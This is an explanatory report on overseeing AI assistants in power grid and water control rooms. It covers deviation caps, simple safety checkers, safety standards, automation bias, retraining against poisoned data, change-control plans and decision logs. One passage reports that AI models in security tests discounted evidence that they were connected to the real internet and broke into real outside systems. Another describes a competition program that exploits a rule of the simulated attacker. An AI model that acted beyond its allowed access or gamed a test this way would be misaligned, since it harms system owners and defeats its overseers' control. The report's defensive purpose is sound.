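Even within these bounds, ten units that each move 20 MW four times an hour can add up to 800 MW in an hour, more than the whole 600 MW reserve. Repeated small mistakes in the same direction are quite likely, because they would all come from the same bad forecast. The operator therefore also needs a cap on the total deviation, such as 100 MW from the schedule the dispatcher last approved.

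The acceptance limit gives a way to choose that cap. In the trial, the average error plus 2.2 standard deviations came to 440 MW, which leaves 160 MW of the reserve for the assistant's own mistakes. A cap of 100 MW fits within that. If the average error drifts to 100 MW, only 60 MW remains, and the operator should lower the cap or require approval for every change. (This cautiously assumes that any generation the assistant wrongly holds back cannot return before the peak.)

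### An independent checker and a simple controller

Fixed caps stay the same however close the equipment is to a dangerous state. A more flexible design lets a complex controller run the process while a simple checker monitors it. If the process gets too close to a dangerous state, the checker switches control to a basic controller that engineers have tested thoroughly. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Aviation engineers usually call the approach run-time assurance.

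A water tank shows how to set the switching point. Suppose an AI system controls the pumps that fill a tank 5 metres high with a base of 100 square metres. The pumps can add at most 50 cubic metres an hour more than customers use, so the level rises by at most *v* = 0.5 metres an hour. The basic controller does one thing, which is to close the inlet valve, and this takes *T* = 0.4 hours. The checker reads the level every Δ = 0.1 hours. It must switch at or below

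*L* = 5 − *v*(*T* + Δ) = 4.75 metres

If the level is just under 4.75 metres at one check, it can reach at most 4.80 metres by the next, and at most 5.00 metres by the time the valve has closed. The tank therefore cannot overflow whatever the AI system does, even if its model is poisoned or has drifted. Engineers need to test only the checker, the valve and the basic controller. But the operator can no longer use the top 25 centimetres of the tank. The operator should also hand control back to the AI only when the level is well below 4.75 metres, or the two controllers may keep taking over from each other.

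The guarantee fails if the inflow can exceed the assumed maximum or if the level sensor is wrong. The checker therefore needs its own sensor, just as the balance check on feeder readings needs independent meters. The checker also guards only against overflow, so an AI system that wasted electricity or let the tank run dry would pass unless engineers added checks for those problems.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a 2025 briefing from a working group of industrial suppliers, describes an older use of the same idea. The software of modern industrial controllers was too large for engineers to verify fully, so for some very high-impact systems they wrapped the controller in a simple logic device that they could test completely.

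A grid is harder to check than a tank, because one change alters the flow on many lines. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' program simulates most of its proposed actions ten minutes ahead. It kept the grid running through 706 of 764 simulated weeks. One of its components, an optimiser that suggests generator settings, completed only 70 when it ran alone. Inside the program, its suggestions take effect only after a simulated check, but the program has many other parts, so the check does not explain the whole difference. Removing one safeguard, which looks further ahead when a line is overloaded, reduced the completed weeks from 706 to 688.

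For the hypothetical assistant, the basic controller could return every unit to the schedule the dispatcher last approved. This would undo the assistant's mistakes, but it could not supply more power than that schedule provided.

As a backup to these limits, the operator keeps safety equipment that the AI cannot alter. In the tank, a float switch could cut power to the pumps at 4.95 metres. On a grid, protective relays do a similar job. The assistant may need to read a relay's status, but no account it uses should be able to change the relay's settings.

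### What functional safety standards allow

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety equipment, based on how often it fails when needed. For equipment that seldom has to act, SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands, SIL 2 one in 100, SIL 3 one in 1,000 and SIL 4 one in 10,000.

It is hard to show by testing alone that a learned model meets such a level. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. SIL 2 would therefore take 300 tests without a failure, and SIL 3 would take 3,000. A model that makes one forecast a day and is retrained every month never reaches 300, because each retraining produces a different model and restarts the count. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

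ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI more fully. It classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety, from models that make decisions inside a safety function to models that engineers have isolated from it so that they cannot affect it. It also distinguishes among AI technologies that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate method exists. The report discusses designs in which a conventional program supervises a model, but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to add them.

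The simplest course for most operators is to keep AI out of the safety function, but they still need to calculate how often the AI will cause that function to be called on. Suppose a protective relay fails once in 100 demands and has to act once in ten years, so an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If a new AI controller overloads the line every year, accidents happen ten times as often, about once in 100 years, even though the relay still meets its SIL.

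### How well people catch an assistant's mistakes

Operators often rely on human review to catch whatever the technical limits miss, but automation bias makes that review less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and follow its advice even when it is wrong. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A dispatcher may also fail to correct a wrong recommendation, since accepting it takes one click and rejecting it means working out an alternative.

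Automation bias may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find the bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Evidence of the bias among experts doing realistic tasks was much weaker. Dispatchers are experts with a great deal at stake, so results from online workers probably overstate how often dispatchers would accept a bad recommendation.

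*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to control-room conditions, in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected the fault early and listed recovery steps. A second group had the same prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. The AI group reacted and recovered faster in the two simpler faults. In the third, which set off a flood of alarms, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but had no clear advantage in the outcome.

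The groups had only about 20 people each, so the experiment may have been too small to detect some benefit from the AI in the third fault. Prioritising alarms, a much simpler aid, was associated with fewer errors in that fault, but with dozens of comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. The experiment measured how much advice helps, not how often people reject bad advice.

### Trials of AI advice for grid operators

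In RTE's 2021 competition, programs ran a simulated grid and could send an alarm when they predicted a failure. To reflect the limits of human attention, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget grew by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, to leave time for a person to study the problem.

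The two best programs each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. One gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures and the other before four. The researchers concluded that neither was trustworthy enough yet. They also found that failures become harder to predict as a program improves. An alarm rule gave useful warnings in 21 of 24 scenarios when they paired it with a program that did nothing, but in only 13 when they paired it with one that could solve many problems itself, because the remaining failures had less obvious causes.

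No people took part, so the alarm budget is only an assumption about operators. It is a modest one, allowing about 1.5 alarms a day over a long period.

Programs have improved since then. In the final test of the 2026 competition, which used a larger grid, the program of Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of 208 scenarios and made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. Part of this success would not carry over to a real grid. The competition's simulated attacker stops attacking if one of its target lines in a region is already disconnected, so the program keeps one line per region switched off. In the researchers' own tests, the program completed 706 of 764 weeks with this trick and 679 without it, while a program that did nothing completed 152.

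TenneT tested its GridOptions tool in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it, as Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) report in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. All eight completed the set tasks, four of them without help. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69.2 out of 100. Only three operators rated the workload, and all three put it at the minimum.

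These results show that the tool is easy to use when its advice is good. The tests included no poor advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so they cannot show whether the operators would notice it. GridOptions may help operators notice it by setting out the advantages and drawbacks of several plans, which gives them a reason to compare the plans instead of just accepting or rejecting one.

AI4REALNET plans more tests of this kind. By September 2025 it had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, along with methods for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report in CORDIS, the EU's research database. The report gives no results from operators.

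### Reviewing 200 recommendations in a shift

Suppose the invented operator made its dispatcher approve every change, including the small ones. The assistant makes 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, and a careful review takes two minutes. Reviewing them all takes 400 of the shift's 720 minutes. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong and the dispatcher catches 60% of those, the number of wrong actions that pass is

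200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 per shift

At least one error gets through on about 55% of shifts. This result depends heavily on the assumed 60% catch rate. A dispatcher who catches 90% of errors lets through an average of 0.2 per shift, while one who catches 30% lets through 1.4. The operator could measure its dispatchers' catch rate by planting errors in a training simulator. If they caught 30 out of 50, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%.

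Recommendations also tend to arrive together. If 80 come between two and four on a hot afternoon and each takes two minutes to review, the dispatcher has 160 minutes of work to do in 120. With a ten-minute veto window, some changes would take effect unread within half an hour. An emergency would be worse, because a major disturbance can produce hundreds or even thousands of alarms (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021, *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*).

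The dispatcher will sometimes reject good recommendations too. If the dispatcher rejects 5% of the 198 good ones, that makes about ten mistaken rejections for every 1.2 correct ones. Even a conscientious person who learns that nine out of ten rejections were mistaken will probably reject less often, which is one way complacency can develop.

The hypothetical operator's existing rule requires approval only for large changes, which makes better use of the dispatcher's time. Suppose 20 of the 200 changes are large and the dispatcher spends ten minutes on each, raising the share of errors caught from 60% to 90%.

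| | Approve all 200 changes | Approve the 20 large changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per shift | 400 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Wrong large changes that pass, per shift | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Wrong small changes that pass, per shift | 0.72 | 1.8 |

The existing rule lets more wrong changes through, but the extra ones are all small, and the 100 MW cap limits their combined effect. Without that cap the rule would be hard to defend, because the 1% error rate is an average. On a day when the forecast is 700 MW too low, most of the small changes could be wrong in the same direction.

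### Should the operator or the tested limit have the final say?

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI gives the human operator the final say. Dispatchers often know things that are not in the data, such as that a pump sounds wrong, because someone at the power station has phoned to tell them. They can also answer for a decision. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, control-room staff accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it fails. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

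Marot and colleagues suggest that constant human supervision of fast control may be physiologically impossible. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over in an emergency, and that they do both badly without practice. Grids already depend on equipment that acts without human approval. Relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and conventional software adjusts generators every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance.

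Relays and conventional control software have this freedom because they are simple and engineers have tested them for decades. Their record therefore supports putting tested limits around an AI assistant more than it supports trusting the assistant itself. However, designers can only set limits against dangers they have thought of, while a dispatcher may notice a new one.

The evidence favours relying on limits for frequent, small or fast actions, and keeping human approval for decisions that are large, slow and hard to undo. Starting a gas unit at three o'clock is a good candidate for approval, because the dispatcher has hours to think about it. The final say is worth much less on a decision that gets two minutes of attention and comes up 200 times a shift. (The advice from CISA and its partners to keep a human in the loop, and the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, both leave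 room for this division.)

### The suppliers' "bright line"

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the suppliers' working group's proposal, sets limits based on the type of AI and how much harm the system could do. The International Society of Automation (ISA) hosted the group, but the proposal is not an official ISA position. In the most critical systems, which include NERC's high-impact category, generative AI such as a chatbot may guide the operator but may not act alone. A person, whom the group calls the "command broker", decides on every action. Other machine learning may act autonomously even in these systems. In the least critical systems, generative AI may take limited actions by itself.

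The rule is practical because it depends on the system under control rather than on how impressive the model is, and because an auditor could easily check whether a chatbot has permission to send commands.

The group's reason for treating the two types differently is less convincing. It argues that machine learning is testable because it can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But a deterministic forecast can still be wrong, and the same input will reproduce the error every time. If the invented assistant were an ordinary machine-learning model, the bright line would let it act alone on a forecast that was 700 MW too low.

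The briefing's own fictional example shows the same problem. A conventional machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power an electric-vehicle charging station can safely draw. An AI assistant passes the advice on, the human operator follows it, and the overloaded feeder disconnects. The error came from the type of AI treated as most trustworthy under the rule, and the operator did not catch it. The group suggests checking the plan against live grid data, a technical limit of the kind described above.

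### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model can write its own commands and try several routes to a goal, so its designers cannot list in advance everything it might do. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes four incidents that year in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

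Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells security services to infrastructure operators, argues in POWER magazine that operators should treat such incidents, which also involved OpenAI's models, as near-misses. The warning seems fair despite his employer's commercial interest. The incidents are much better evidence that an agent is not contained just by being told where it is than of how often an agent in a control room would misbehave. They are weak evidence of the latter because they took place in tests that asked the models to attack something, and did not involve power grids or water systems.

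An operator's limits should therefore work regardless of the agent's assumptions. An agent told only to advise may misread or ignore that instruction, so it should have an account that cannot send commands, on a computer with no route to the control network. Test systems need the same separation, with no live connection to the plant and no passwords that work there. If the invented operator later wanted such an agent to adjust generators, the agent's commands should pass through the same permitted list, 20 MW and 100 MW limits, and checker as any other program's.

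## Approving retraining and other model changes

Operators usually correct drift by retraining, but retraining is also how poisoned data enter a model. Freezing a model keeps out new poisoned data but lets the model become less accurate. Suppose the hypothetical operator stops retraining while peak demand grows by 200 MW a year in a way the model's inputs do not capture. With a standard deviation of 200 MW, the forecast meets its acceptance limit only until its average error exceeds 160 MW, which takes less than ten months. If the operator retrains every month instead, an attacker who controls some of the readings gets 12 chances a year to corrupt the model.

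### Why ordinary change control fits badly

Ordinary change control relies on changes being rare and on a reviewer being able to judge a change by reading it. If an engineer raises a relay's trip setting from 800 to 900 amperes, a colleague can work out which faults will no longer trip the relay. A retrained model runs the same code with different weights. The reviewer can see that thousands of weights have changed, but cannot tell from them what the model will forecast for a hot day, and every forecast may have changed. Authorising and recording the change, as CIP-010 and SP 800-53 require for many system changes, does not show the reviewer what the retrained model will forecast.

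Medical regulators have the same difficulty. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out that traditional validation assumes a system stays as it was when the regulator approved it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) discusses the resulting "update problem" of whether a regulator should authorise only the version it evaluated or let the model go on learning. In either case, someone has to measure what retraining did to the model's outputs.

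### A release procedure

For each release, the operator first copies the checked readings, records the copy's hash and trains the model only on that copy. Otherwise somebody could alter the database between the checks and the training run, and nobody could later reconstruct which data the model was trained on. NIST suggests in its draft outline that organisations give training pipelines their own accounts, restricted to specific datasets, which would make such tampering harder.

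Engineers then train the model and save the code, library versions, settings and random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. A colleague uses this record to repeat the run on another computer. If the two models' forecasts differ by more than rounding, one of the runs used something missing from the record, such as an extra data file or a tampered library.

Retraining on the same data with a different random seed might produce a worse model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that developers state an upper limit on how often a training recipe produces a model below a declared standard. If 5% of runs fell short, an operator that retrained monthly would have a 46% chance of getting at least one substandard model in a year. Good test results for one month's model therefore don't justify skipping the tests on the next.

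Next, the old and new models forecast the same days from a frozen test set, which holds trusted data that the operator keeps out of all training. Suppose the set has 200 days and the daily difference between the two models' errors has a standard deviation of 100 MW. The average difference has a standard error of 100/√200, or about 7 MW, so the test can reveal small effects of a faulty training run or a new numerical library. Engineers should compare the hottest days separately, because a targeted attack may affect only those.

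A frozen test set reflects only past conditions, so the operator also needs to hold back some recent days from training and test on those. The table uses two invented cases to show why the operator also needs independent meters. In the first, demand has really grown by 100 MW. In the second, demand is unchanged, but falsified readings from 15 feeders understate it by 120 MW. Each new model has fully learned what its recent data contained. The figures in the table are average errors, calculated as actual minus forecast.

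| Model | Frozen test set | Recent days, peak from feeder readings | Recent days, peak from independent meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model after real growth | 0 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| New model that learned the growth | −100 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| New model that learned the false readings | 120 MW | 0 MW | 120 MW |

An operator that used only the frozen test set would reject the model that had correctly learned the growth, and it would accept the poisoned model if it used only recent feeder readings. It can tell which new model is right by using readings from the meters at power stations and at the borders of the grid, because it did not train either model on them.

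Repeated use also makes a frozen test set less reliable. If engineers train ten equally good models and release the one with the best score, luck alone will make that model look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, or roughly 11 MW here. The operator can limit this by adding new trusted days every year and removing old ones.

A model that passes these tests goes into a parallel run. It receives live data and makes a forecast every morning, but neither the dispatcher nor the assistant uses the result. The parallel run catches faults that stored data cannot show, such as a temperature file that arrives after the forecast is due.

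Nobody acts on the forecasts in a parallel run, so it can't show how people and programs will respond to them. The operator can find out by releasing the model in stages. For the first two weeks, the dispatcher might use the new forecast while the assistant needs approval for every change based on it. Staff might then notice that the assistant recommends an extra gas unit almost every day, because the new forecasts tend to be just above the threshold for recommending one.

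The old model stays installed and keeps forecasting, so the dispatcher can switch back to it within minutes. This shortens any failure that the tests missed, including one caused by a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in them. If poisoning began months ago, the previous version may be affected too, so the operator should keep several versions along with their data snapshots.

### How long a parallel run has to last

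Suppose the old model's long record shows an average error of zero, and the retrained model is biased by 30 MW. If the daily errors of the two models differ with a standard deviation of 100 MW and each day is independent, the average difference after *n* days has a standard error of

100/√*n* MW

After 14 days the standard error is 27 MW, so a bias of 30 MW is only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The run has to last about 44 days for the bias to equal two standard errors, and even then the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. The operator would need about 90 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

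A parallel run is less informative if the old model has drifted. Both models' errors are measured against the same actual peak, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the two forecasts, which does not show which model is more accurate. The operator would then have to judge the new model by its own errors. These have a standard deviation of 200 MW, so a 30 MW bias would take about 178 days to reach two standard errors.

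With monthly retraining, the next candidate arrives before a 44-day run ends. But a 30 MW bias does little harm by itself, since it raises the average error plus 2.2 standard deviations from 440 to 470 MW, still below the 600 MW limit. Reaching the limit would take a bias of 160 MW, which is six standard errors after 14 days, so a two-week run is long enough to catch a dangerous change in the average error, though too short to catch a slightly worse model.

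However, small biases can add up. If six successive models each forecast 30 MW lower than the one before, the last is 180 MW too low, although each may have passed a comparison with its predecessor. Also comparing every candidate with the original model would reveal the shift, and the CUSUM would probably trigger an alarm before the sixth release.

The operator could also retrain every three months, which would leave time for a longer run. If the current model has broken its acceptance limit, the fallback makes the forecasts while the new model is tested.

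### Getting future updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally authorise a significant change to a medical device before the maker can sell the new version. The median time from submission to clearance was 162 days for the 168 machine-learning devices it authorised in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). At that pace, a maker that submitted a retrained version every month would have about five versions waiting for review at any time.

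A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then release the updates described in the plan without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists a limited number of specific changes and states how often they will happen and whether software will make them automatically
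- a modification protocol, which covers data management, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and the way updates reach users
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together

The maker must keep test data separate from training data. The FDA expects the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which guards against small losses in performance adding up over several updates. If a version fails its criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable, but a careless company could abuse it. Departing from the plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

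FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows retraining to speed up detection if accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission. A version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug does need one, because the plan does not mention dose changes.

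Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are optional, and few AI devices have one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 of 168 (16.7%) for 2024 alone. Both counts can be right only if the share with plans was unusually high in 2024. Neither study measured whether devices with plans stay more accurate.

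An update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from CT scans, shows how a plan works in practice. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested the program's second version against the authorised one on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to detect more than 30% of cases, correctly rule out the disease in more than 80% of the other patients, and be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old version on either measure. It met all of these conditions.

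The 30% floor matters because a ten-point margin is generous for a program that detects 41% of cases. Without the floor, if each version were compared only with the last, three successive losses of nine points would reduce the detection rate to 14%. However, the update was tested on the same patients used to validate the original version, and it added new inputs, such as age and lung capacity, instead of retraining the program on newer patients. The case is therefore better evidence that a maker can follow a plan than that plans protect against drift or poisoning.

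### Would a change plan suit a grid or water operator?

The contents of such a plan would suit the invented operator well. Its plan could cover monthly retraining with the same inputs and type of model, subject to the tests above. It would exclude new inputs, forecasts above 35 °C and any extra authority for the assistant, which would each need a separate decision. The operator could also check the plan's criteria easily because it sees outcomes daily.

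Approval by a regulator is harder to transfer to the grid. Device makers are willing to write a plan because it spares them later submissions, but NERC does not authorise forecasting models before use, so a grid operator has no submissions to avoid. A new approval scheme could also be slow. According to NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), existing rules require a utility that wants to field-test new technology to first have an approved request to write or revise a standard. Standards projects take at least a year, and some take many. The white paper proposes freer regional trials, including trials of AI, but these would be for exploring new technology, not for approving each operator's updates.

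It would be more practical for the head of system operations to approve the plan and for an auditor to check afterwards that engineers followed it. However, the operator would then set its own limits and might choose lenient ones. A regulator could reduce that risk by reviewing the limits for the few models whose failure could interrupt supply.

A small water utility may not have the staff for a monthly procedure. If it buys a model that recommends chlorine doses, the vendor could write one plan for all its customers and run most of the tests. The utility would still need to run the new version alongside the current one and compare the new version's predictions with laboratory samples that the vendor did not use for training, because the vendor's tests may not reflect the local water.

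### "Substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance, but with less outside review. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining that the provider planned and described in the technical documentation therefore does not require a new assessment.

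*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. A provider might write only that it will retrain the model periodically on new data. The FDA would be unlikely to accept such a vague plan, but a provider of infrastructure AI assesses its own compliance, so it is possible that nobody outside the company will read the description until something goes wrong. The provider must still maintain the declared accuracy in every retrained version, and a regulator can enforce that duty.

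Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A utility that retrains a purchased model on its own readings could take on those duties if the vendor's assessment did not cover local retraining.

### Updates from a vendor whose model the operator cannot inspect

When a vendor updates its own model, the operator usually cannot check a snapshot of the training data or repeat the training run. It can still test the outputs, so it should treat each update as a new model and start by running it on the frozen test set. If the vendor has given notice and left the old version available, the operator can then run both versions in parallel.

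Some vendors change models without notice. The operator can detect many of these changes by sending the service the same stored inputs every night, such as those from 200 past days. An unchanged forecasting model should return the same 200 forecasts, so any difference beyond rounding means the vendor has altered something. The operator can then withdraw the assistant's permission to act on the forecasts until it has tested the new version.

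This is harder with a language model, whose answers can vary even when the model has not changed, so the operator has to score many answers and compare the totals. If an assistant answered 180 of 200 test questions correctly last month and 160 this month, the drop of ten percentage points is nearly three standard errors and probably real. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA suggested a similar approach, re-benchmarking modified devices, in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. If another language model marks the answers, the operator must keep that model fixed too, or it may mistake stricter marking for a worse assistant. It should also keep the questions private, because a vendor that trains on them will raise its score without improving its model.

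Vendors sometimes combine a new model and a security patch in one update. To fix the known weakness promptly without relying on an untested model, the operator can install the update and use its fallback until the model passes the tests. It can also ask the vendor to deliver future patches and models separately.

With a cloud service, the old version of the model may disappear on the day of the update, so the operator can't return to it. A small utility may be unable to prevent this, but it can make sure its fallback runs on its own computers and doesn't depend on the vendor.

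## Keeping records, reporting failures and auditing the whole

An auditor may ask about a decision months after the assistant made it. By then the hypothetical operator has retrained its forecasting model several times, and the dispatcher who was on duty may remember little. The operator can show what happened only if it stored the right information at the time.

### What a decision log has to hold

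A good log entry lets someone who was not in the control room reconstruct a decision. This example describes a hypothetical July afternoon when the forecast was 700 MW too low.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Weekday; forecast temperature 34 °C; yesterday's peak 9,350 MW; hash of the stored input file |
| Model version | July release, with the hashes of the model file and numerical library |
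| Output | Forecast peak of 9,400 MW; recommendation at 14:02 to hold back a gas unit |
| Confidence | Standard deviation of 200 MW over the last 90 days; inside the operating domain |
| Authority | Large change, needs approval |
| Human response | Dispatcher approved at 14:05; reason given: "reserves adequate" |
| Outcome, added that evening | Actual peak of 10,100 MW |

Many forecasting models produce a single number with no measure of confidence, so the operator has to estimate confidence from the model's recent errors. Recording the two times shows that the dispatcher had three minutes to think, which recording only the word "approved" would not. If the assistant runs on a language model, the operator should also store the text it received, the documents it looked up and the commands it sent.

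The log is cheap to store. At 200 recommendations a shift, two shifts a day and 20 kilobytes per entry, it grows by about 3 gigabytes a year.

NERC's *CIP-015-1*, the standard on monitoring inside protected networks, requires operators to keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years, and auditors can ask for proof going back to the last audit if that was longer ago. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems. Six months is too short for the invented forecast, because a fault that appears only on the hottest afternoons might go unnoticed until the following summer. The model also trains on three years of data, so a false reading can affect its forecasts for that long. Keeping the logs and data snapshots for four years would cover that period and leave a year to investigate.

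The operator also has to protect the log from later editing. It can include in each entry the hash of the previous entry, so that a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An insider with full access could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, but if the operator sends the latest hash to an outside party every evening, the new chain won't match the hashes already sent.

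### Why a later explanation is weaker evidence

Suppose an auditor asks in September why the assistant held back the gas unit in July. An engineer runs the current model on the July inputs and gets a forecast of 9,900 MW, which would have led the assistant to start the unit. The current model therefore cannot explain the July decision.

If the operator saved the July model, the engineer can run that instead, get 9,400 MW again, and then see how the forecast changes when the temperature is a degree higher or yesterday's peak is different. This analysis is also done after the decision, but it is good evidence because the auditor can repeat it and compare the result with the log. A written explanation from a vendor's tool is weaker evidence because it usually approximates how the model behaves, and nobody can check that it explains the right decision unless the original output is on record.

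The dispatcher's reasoning cannot be rerun. Anyone who knows that the peak reached 10,100 MW will find the warning signs obvious, and a dispatcher who expects blame has a motive to remember the afternoon differently. A short reason written at the time avoids both problems. If the operator required a reason for all 200 recommendations, dispatchers would repeat a stock phrase, so it should require one only for large changes and rejections.

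### The dismissed alerts

Eric Swidey, founder of a company that sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, argues in Utility Dive that grid operators are about to create a large gap in their records. CIP-015-1 will require them to monitor their internal networks from October 2028, and many will use AI to sort the results. In Swidey's example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts for staff. Nobody records why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. By the time an auditor asks why, the vendor may have retrained the model three times, and the auditor will not accept "the model determined it" as an explanation.

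Swidey wants operators to demand a record of every decision as the tool makes it, a second system that challenges each decision before it becomes final, and logs that nobody can alter.

The standard requires less than Swidey suggests. Operators must have a method for evaluating anomalous activity and show that they use it. NERC's examples of evidence include a description of the method, the actions staff took or the procedure for escalating alerts, but not a reason for each dismissal. Operators must keep data on activity they judge anomalous until they have dealt with it, but they need not keep data irrelevant to the anomalies they detect. The drafting team deliberately left out a requirement to keep irrelevant data, explaining in NERC (2024), a set of comments on the draft, that it did not want to force operators to keep large amounts of it.

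What the operator must do about the 9,500 dismissed events depends largely on how it defines "anomalous". If the definition leaves detection to the AI tool, those events were never anomalies and need no evaluation. If the monitoring system has already detected 10,000 anomalies and the AI tool evaluates them, the operator has to show an auditor that the tool's method works. Texas RE's *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, advice from the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, recommends that operators consider how they define the word and keep the criteria on file.

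Swidey's legal warning is therefore too strong, but the practical advice is mostly good. A two-kilobyte summary of each dismissal would take up about 7 gigabytes a year. The second AI system is harder to justify, because it may well make the same mistakes as the first if the two were trained on similar data.

### What a sample of dismissals can prove

A complete log shows what the tool dismissed, but not whether it was right to. Staff can find out by reviewing a random sample. By the same 3/*n* rule as for safety tests, if 300 dismissals contain no error, staff can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. (If 1% were wrong, the chance of finding no error among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%.)

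One percent of 9,500 is still 95 events a day. Reviewing 300 events at two minutes each would take ten hours, so a small team could instead review ten a day for a month. The result would describe the month's average, and the team would have to start again if the vendor changed the model halfway through. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every error. If they spot only half, finding none in the sample shows only that the error rate is below about 2%.

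Sampling is very poor at finding a rare, targeted miss. If an attacker has designed one event a day to look harmless, a daily sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including it. Over 30 days, the chance of picking at least one of these events rises to about 62%, but the reviewer might dismiss it too. A sample of dismissals also can't reveal an attack that the monitoring system never flagged.

Staff can improve their chances of catching wrongly dismissed attacks by reviewing every dismissal that involves the most sensitive equipment, such as the computers engineers use to change relay settings. They can also send harmless copies of known attacks through a test network and count how many the tool dismisses. With either method, staff will still miss an attack that nobody has imagined.

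### When a failure counts as a reportable incident

Reporting rules exist so that other operators and the authorities can respond. Most of them look for an attacker, and drift has none.

NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-008-6* (2019) defines a Cyber Security Incident as a malicious act or suspicious event that compromises or disrupts certain protected systems, or attempts to. Under the same definitions, an incident becomes reportable when it has actually compromised or disrupted a system that performs reliability tasks, or the electronic defences around more important systems. Operators then have one hour to report it, and they must report certain attempts by the end of the next day. Falsified feeder readings are certainly suspicious, but if the forecast's server is outside the CIP standards and the control system ran normally, an operator could argue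 that nothing covered by CIP-008 was disrupted.

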